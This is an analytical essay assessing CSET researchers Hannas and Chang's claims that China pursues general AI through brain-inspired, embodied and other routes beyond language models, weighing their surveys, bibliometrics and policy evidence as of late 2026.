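Papers on brain-inspired AI nearly doubled between 2015 and 2016, the year China approved its national brain project. The authors give no total for all Chinese papers, so some of the growth may reflect more publishing in general.

They also argued that this work came before China's interest in AI itself. The 30 institutions opened in 2013 on average, compared with 2017 for China's new AI colleges and institutes. But the records for the second group begin in 2015, so its average could not be earlier than that. Their own 2019 report mentions a Chinese AI association founded in 1981 and a national AI laboratory that opened at Tsinghua in 1990. They have better evidence for the narrower claim that brain science appeared among the government's research priorities years before AI did.

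They linked the brain research programme to their earlier subject, technology transfer. In one brain laboratory, 17 of the 32 staff had come through talent plans. A 2016 Communist Party list of fields for recruiting foreign scientists put brain-inspired computing third in its first category, after two branches of mathematics. Hannas and Chang wrote in *PRISM* that technology transfer was a "stunning advantage" for China. They named its near monopoly on laboratory monkeys as another, but acknowledged in a note that findings from monkeys may not apply to people.

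The experts they consulted were more reserved. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute said that, judging by the lack of papers in top journals, a major Chinese brain-mapping project had "netted only modest new scientific insights". David Markowitz, who ran a US government programme on brain circuits, said that China's work on functional connections seemed to rely entirely on one kind of brain scan.

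Jennifer Wang noted that some provincial institutes had spent the new money on their old research. Wang also pointed out that Chinese brain mappers often used zebrafish larvae, whose brains are so different from ours that the findings may not apply to humans. But Wang also saw a core of scientists with a genuine interest in brain-inspired AI, and in April 2020 a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute ranked in the top ten of an international brain-mapping contest.

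Hannas, Chang and their co-authors called the programme "credible" but saw no sign of breakthroughs in key areas. They thought China was unlikely to reach human-level AI soon.

### The survey of Chinese scientists

For the 2020 report, the team also surveyed Chinese researchers. They sent an anonymous online questionnaire of 42 questions to 842 people, 390 of them specialists in brain-inspired AI and 452 generalists in AI or neuroscience. The survey was open from 5 January to 4 March 2020, which overlapped with the Chinese New Year holiday and the first wave of COVID-19. The team received 49 complete responses, 24 from specialists and 25 from generalists, a response rate of 5.8 percent.

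Of these respondents, 74 percent expected brain-inspired AI to lead eventually to AGI, which the questionnaire defined as human-equivalent intelligence or better. Most of them thought AGI was more than ten years away. Ninety-six percent wanted international structures and agreements to keep the next generation of AI safe. Ninety-two percent saw too little basic research as an obstacle for China, while only 16 percent saw funding as one.

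Of the 49 respondents, 36 (74 percent) expected AGI and 47 (96 percent) favoured international structures. If they had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 60 to 84 percent for the first share and about 86 to 99 percent for the second.

Of those who completed the survey, 86 percent had studied or worked abroad and 88 percent considered foreign collaboration important to their research. But they were not a random sample, because 793 people did not complete the survey, and those who answer questions from an American university may be unusually keen on international cooperation.

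Comparisons between specialists and generalists are weaker still. Among specialists, 83 percent expected AGI, against 64 percent of generalists, a difference of four or five people. Specialists were also more likely to say there was no concern about AI safety in China. The authors wrote of specialists' "lesser concern with AI safety", but the question was about concern in China generally, so the answers don't show how worried the specialists themselves were.

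Some working Chinese scientists in the survey expected brain research to lead to AGI and wanted international safeguards, but the survey cannot support the claim in the report's summary that "Chinese scientists agree almost unanimously" on safeguards. In *PRISM*, Hannas and Chang repeated the 74 percent figure without giving the number of respondents.

### Brain-computer interfaces for healthy people

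In 2020, Chinese research on brain-computer interfaces mostly used electrodes on the scalp. A Chinese review of progress in 2017 described a scalp system that transmitted 6.3 bits per second as the fastest yet reported. That is a little over one choice per second from a keyboard with 40 keys. The reviewers expected the system to help bring brain-computer interfaces into the daily lives of healthy people.

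*Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, published by Hannas, Chang and Chou in March 2024, covers research on healthy users. While the study was under way, Hannas testified that it concerned the use of interfaces for aims associated with AGI, such as "twin brains" and, at the extreme, "digital immortality". He said the route to AGI would be cognitive enhancement through direct links between people's brains and AI.

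Hannas quoted a 2021 conference paper by Wu Zhaohui, later a vice-minister of science, as evidence of the ambition. Wu wanted to build a virtual brain based on how people process information, then join it to a biological brain through an interface. A bibliometric study can show how many scientists publish on such ideas, but researchers would have to test an interface on healthy people to find out whether it improves their thinking. In 2020 Wang knew of few Chinese studies that put electrodes inside people's skulls, and hospitals often labelled those "rehabilitation studies".

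## Is China working toward general AI by its own route?

Hannas and Chang are interested in brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces mainly as possible routes to general AI. They claim that China is trying to build general AI and is spreading its effort over more routes than the United States, where companies have put most of their money into large language models. They have better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

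### Evidence that China seeks general AI

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. The plan also sought a "first-mover advantage". Hannas and colleagues explained in 2022 that such an advantage could matter more in AI than in other technologies, because if AI can design better AI, the leader may keep pulling further ahead.

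Their July 2022 report profiled some 30 organisations across mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. A national engineering laboratory led by Baidu announced in 2017 that it would build a research platform for general AI. In June 2021, Alibaba's research academy announced a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which it wanted to become the world's leading general AI model. Five months later, the academy released a model ten times as large. The authors chose organisations partly for their declared intentions, so the list shows that prominent companies and institutes said they wanted general AI, but not how many others had no such aim.

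In May 2023, Chang and Hannas published a study of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which clearly aims to develop general AI. The institute opened in 2020 under Zhu Songchun, a computer vision scientist who had run a research centre at UCLA for 18 years. According to CSET's January 2025 report, Zhu founded it on the premise that language models are a dead end. BIGAI promises "small data, big tasks", meaning AI that learns many skills from little data. In October 2022 it became the host of China's only national key laboratory of general AI. This is strong evidence that part of the Chinese state wants general AI, but it doesn't show how high a priority it is for the state.

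For the July 2023 study, the team selected 850 scientific papers by hand. Most dealt with particular abilities, such as memory or reasoning, and 61 discussed general AI without tackling a specific problem. The team inferred a "broad talent base" from the 1,760 Chinese authors listed in the report, but only 245 of them, or 14 percent, appeared on more than one paper. Sixty-six papers had an author with an American affiliation and 18 had one with a British affiliation. The team concluded that foreign partners helped but did not drive the work.

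The authors also found that the research was concentrated in Beijing. They attributed 587 papers, or 70 percent of the corpus, to five institutions there: 153 to Peking University, 152 to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, 139 to Tsinghua University, 104 to the academy's own university and 39 to BIGAI. The total can include a joint paper more than once. Even a paper by one person could be counted twice, because the team recorded up to two affiliations per author. Xu Bo, for example, directs the Institute of Automation and is a dean at the academy's university.

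The true share could be anywhere from 18 percent, if the 153 Peking University papers included all the others, to 69 percent, if there was no overlap. Institutional credits give a better idea of the concentration. The study's 370 Chinese institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, or about 1,440 credits in total, and the five in Beijing held 41 percent of them, which clearly makes Beijing the main centre in this corpus.

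How much this proves depends on what "general AI" means. In a 2022 report, Hannas and Chang distinguished the Chinese term from "AGI", but they have since moved away from that distinction. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, a later interview by Kuo for *The Diplomat*, they said that Chinese writers use the two terms interchangeably and that both countries have the same "endgame". A translator's note in CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu* still cites the 2022 report for the earlier distinction.

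Under the older definition, most ambitious AI laboratories anywhere are seeking general AI. Under the newer one, saying that Chinese organisations are seeking it requires evidence that they want human-level AI. Statements by Zhu and the language-model company DeepSeek are evidence of this, but a paper on improving a robot's memory is not.

### Chinese criticism of language models

The January 2025 report quotes ten senior Chinese scientists on the limits of language models. Zhu, the harshest, compares China's progress with these models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation believes that AI must mirror the structure of the brain, and is building a system from spiking neural networks, which imitate the timed pulses of real neurons.

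Others are much less hostile to language models and want to add to them, whereas Zhu and Zeng want a different foundation. Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, thinks making models larger "still has a long way to go" but won't guarantee general AI. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wants to combine language models with brain-inspired AI and physical bodies. Xu Bo and the neuroscientist Pu Muming expect interaction with an environment to help language models grow toward general AI.

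The team also searched for papers since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 78, dropped 15 as off topic, and had an expert review the other 63. The expert highlighted 24 that addressed weaknesses of language models. From these papers and the quotations, the team inferred that "major elements" of China's AI community doubt that language models can reach general AI, and are considering or pursuing alternatives.

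Some of the 24 papers explore different approaches, such as spiking networks and a chip that computes with light. But others are about fine-tuning language models with less compute, writing better prompts, or adapting models to specialist fields. People who expect language models to succeed would write such papers too. The study did not compare the 24 papers with American ones, and the authors acknowledge that the Chinese criticisms resemble those of Western experts.

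Official plans are better evidence that the Chinese state supports several routes. In May 2023 Beijing's city government called for "new paths" to general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired AI. This was the last of five items in its section on general AI technology. The other four were about language models, so the city supported alternatives but put most of its emphasis on the same approach as America.

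The authors suggest that state support for other routes to general AI could repeat China's success in solar panels, of which it makes at least 75 percent. But engineers already knew that solar panels worked when China began to invest in them, and nobody has yet built general AI from a brain-inspired design. Brain-computer interfaces look even less promising. While preparing the 2023 study, the team found 4,078 Chinese papers on them, but only a few focused specifically on general AI.

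### Wuhan's social simulator

*Wuhan's AI Development* (May 2025) describes the city as a test bed for general AI that learns from its surroundings. The Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local institute have developed Zidong Taichu, a large generative model that runs at Wuhan's AI computing centre and serves industry. Another institute, which Peking University and the city founded in 2022, is building a "large-scale social simulator" with Zhu as chief scientist.

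The institute's executive director, Wu Zhiqiang, said in June 2024 that the basic platform was complete, and Zhu presented version 1.0 that October. In March 2025 Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at BIGAI, described the platform as a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could test the long-term effects of decisions. Zhu also expected to use it to monitor population flow. All three have a stake in the project, and the report includes no outside test of how well it works.

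The report's figures cover ordinary use of AI. An industry association counted 995 AI companies in Wuhan in 2023, and the computing centre reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024. Neither figure is evidence that a factory's data is making a general AI more capable.

The authors inferred that the simulator would learn from the people it helped to govern and could develop into AGI. They also inferred that Wuhan was the first step in a national rollout, partly because a local institute aims to serve "the whole country", a group at Tsinghua had built a similar testbed, and China often tries out technology in one city first. They cited funding guidelines from China's National Natural Science Foundation to confirm that the state backed the simulator. But the passage they quote supports realistic simulations with many AI agents and doesn't mention Wuhan. A city government could find a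 simulator useful for predicting crowds even if the simulator never became AGI.

### Embodied AI

The theory behind embodied AI is that a robot can learn from direct feedback from the world, whereas a language model is trained only on people's descriptions of it. A robot that drops a box because it misjudged the weight can learn from the mistake. Networked robots could also share what they learn. CSET's December 2025 report on the subject covers simulated bodies as well as physical ones, following Chinese usage.

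They quoted Chinese scientists in ten entries, all favourable. Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called embodied intelligence "the only way" to develop AI sustainably. The authors saw a "broad consensus", but they set out to illustrate support and did not poll the field. Huang, Pu, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua and the former vice-minister Wu Zhaohui also appeared in the January report, so the two reports are not independent samples of opinion.

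The policy evidence is more substantial. A national standards guide from October 2024 grades embodied systems in stages, the last of which is AGI. In February 2025, Beijing's city government planned to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). The premier's annual work report included embodied intelligence for the first time in March, and in October the Communist Party's Central Committee named it as a target for faster development.

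The authors counted papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "embodied AI", and found that output rose from spring 2023. This shows growing interest in the subject, but a paper on gripping a cup may have nothing to do with AGI. The authors conceded that they did not know how much of the work would speed up AGI, and that embodiment alone would not produce it. Their executive summary makes a stronger claim, that China is "on a path" to achieve AGI and enrich itself at the same time.

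Embodied AI can also build on language models, so it is only partly an alternative to them. In guidance from November 2023, China's industry ministry called for humanoid robots with a "brain" based on large AI models. Pu likewise said that a language model could serve as the robot's brain.

### Applications first, or the same route as America?

Many analysts see the same robots and factories as signs of a more practical strategy. According to The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), Beijing puts long-term development first while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) described Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical products, and talking less about AGI. It named two exceptions, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba chief executive Eddie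 Wu, who both run leading Chinese AI developers.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, made similar arguments in newspaper articles in 2025. In a reply that year on CSET's website, the team agreed that American companies had focused too narrowly on language models, but argued that China had "by no means de-emphasized" AGI and was pursuing it alongside practical applications. A factory robot, for example, can do useful work while collecting data for a more general system.

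They also argued, in an endnote to the December report, that the Chinese term for general AI includes the idea of applications because it literally means "general-use" AI. A term's wording is weak evidence of what a government wants, and the argument fits badly with their advice in *The Diplomat* not to get "hung up on psycholinguistic nuances".

Others share their view that the two goals go together. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces AGI from an implicit aim in 2017 to an explicit one by 2025, alongside the use of AI across the economy. Some of the disagreement comes from treating "China" as one actor, when BIGAI and DeepSeek can want AGI while a provincial official mainly wants more productive factories. The newsletter ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, with separate questions about policymakers,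 laboratories and investors.

A different objection is that leading Chinese companies are simply following the American route. Brookings notes that they are "rushing to build world-class foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. In a July 2024 interview with Kuo in *China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence*, Hannas accepted much of this, saying that China was "furiously pursuing" language models while "shrewdly hedging its bets". Two years earlier, he and his colleagues had written that big-data approaches received most of the resources in China, as elsewhere.

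How heavily China is investing in alternative approaches to general AI remains in dispute. In 2023 the authors wrote that measuring this investment would be "a useful exercise". Their three 2025 reports name plans, institutes and papers, but they don't add up spending on each route or compare it with American spending. American laboratories and universities also work on robots and brain-inspired AI, so such work in China doesn't establish that China is more diversified.

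### How the claims look in late 2026

Chinese policy in 2026 puts more emphasis on applications, without dropping AGI. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the government's annual work report called for expanding "AI+", its programme for using AI across the economy. The latest five-year plan makes embodied AI a target industry. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says the benefits policymakers see in embodied AI include economic growth, military power and "possibly" AGI.

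CGTN reports that Chinese embodied-AI companies raised about 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. China shipped roughly 90 percent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, according to the consultancy APCO's *China and Robots*, and aims to have 10,000 in commercial use by the end of 2026. Hannas and Chang were right to take robotics seriously. But investors would fund robots that can do factory work whether or not they lead to AGI, so this growth is equally consistent with the view that China puts applications first.

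China has made its clearest progress toward general AI with language models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12–14 months to about two or three months. In September 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS counted at least seven Chinese developers of advanced AI systems. Some of the progress may depend on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, but Brookings judges that this only partly explains it.

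In their Wuhan report, Hannas and his co-authors cited DeepSeek as a reminder that China might have other routes to AGI, such as better algorithms. DeepSeek's algorithms made language models cheaper to build and run, so its success is evidence for an efficient version of the American route, not for brain-inspired AI.

Some of the criticisms of language models are also out of date. In January 2025 the authors wrote that these models had no explicit mechanism for reasoning, and that there was "no theoretical basis" for expecting it to emerge from better prediction. They thought that making a model work through a problem in steps was an improvement but didn't solve the underlying problem. About a year later, Brookings was comparing DeepSeek's V3.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and on tasks that a model carries out as an agent. Models have improved further since,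 and poor reasoning is no longer a good argument that language models can't lead to general AI.

The objection that language models lack physical experience has held up better, because a model that reasons well may still need a body to learn some skills. Even so, Chinese engineers are increasingly combining the two approaches. Some Chinese experts also remain sceptical. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*, Mei Hong of Peking University complained that people exaggerate isolated successes of AI and promise too much. This criticism of hype doesn't necessarily imply support for another route to AGI.

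Chang told Kuo (2024), in *China's Bid to Lead the World in AI*, that Chinese leadership in AI by 2030 was "plausible, even probable". The narrowing gap between models makes this more plausible, but if China takes the lead by then, language models will probably have contributed more than the alternatives she and Hannas emphasise.

### Their views on AI safety

Hannas and Chang take an interest in Zhu's proposal to give an AI values that guide what it explores and learns, though they do not claim to know how to make general AI safe. BIGAI's test for general AI includes five kinds of value, from basic self-interest to the good of a group. In the January 2025 report, the authors agreed with Zhu that language models lack a built-in system of values, and that training them on people's feedback is a laborious and uncertain remedy.

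They worry about whose values a Chinese system would have. Hannas told Kuo in 2024 that he was most concerned that China's rulers would use AI to perpetuate their power "under the guise of 'safety'". He also said that Chinese scientists have fewer qualms than Western ones about a future dominated by AGI. His team's 2020 survey gives some reason to doubt this, since 47 of its 49 respondents wanted international safeguards.

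The July 2023 report states their policy views most fully. They welcome contact with Chinese scientists working on advanced AI, most of whom have worked or will work abroad. They want the United States to record these connections and encourage them as a basis for talks on shared concerns, including safety. In their work on technology transfer, however, they treat some of the same connections as channels for acquiring American know-how. Chinese scientists may be reluctant to talk if they suspect the record will also be used to track technology transfer.

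They also want both countries to keep their research visible. They cite the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more missiles. If China restricts access to its journals, they argue, Americans may assume the worst and turn to spying, which would lead to even more secrecy in science.

Monitoring is meant to guard against exaggerated claims as well as surprise. The authors proposed testing Chinese claims so that the United States and its allies would not be "led down blind alleys". For example, independent engineers could check whether a robot that performs well in a simulation can do the same job in an unfamiliar factory.

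In 2023, the authors called an "unrestrained race to the top" risky, but they also saw risks in unilateral limits on AGI, agreements that rely on trust because nobody can verify them, and ethical rules that only one side follows. A more hopeful view in The Wire China is that China is not racing toward AGI and is eager to cooperate on risks. If that is right, the United States would give up less by slowing down than Hannas and Chang fear.

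An agreement would still need verification, and the monitoring they propose could provide only part of it because it relies on public information. Analysts reading journals and government notices could find out who is working on general AI and what support they have. Inspectors would probably need access to a company's data centres to check that it had kept to a limit on training.
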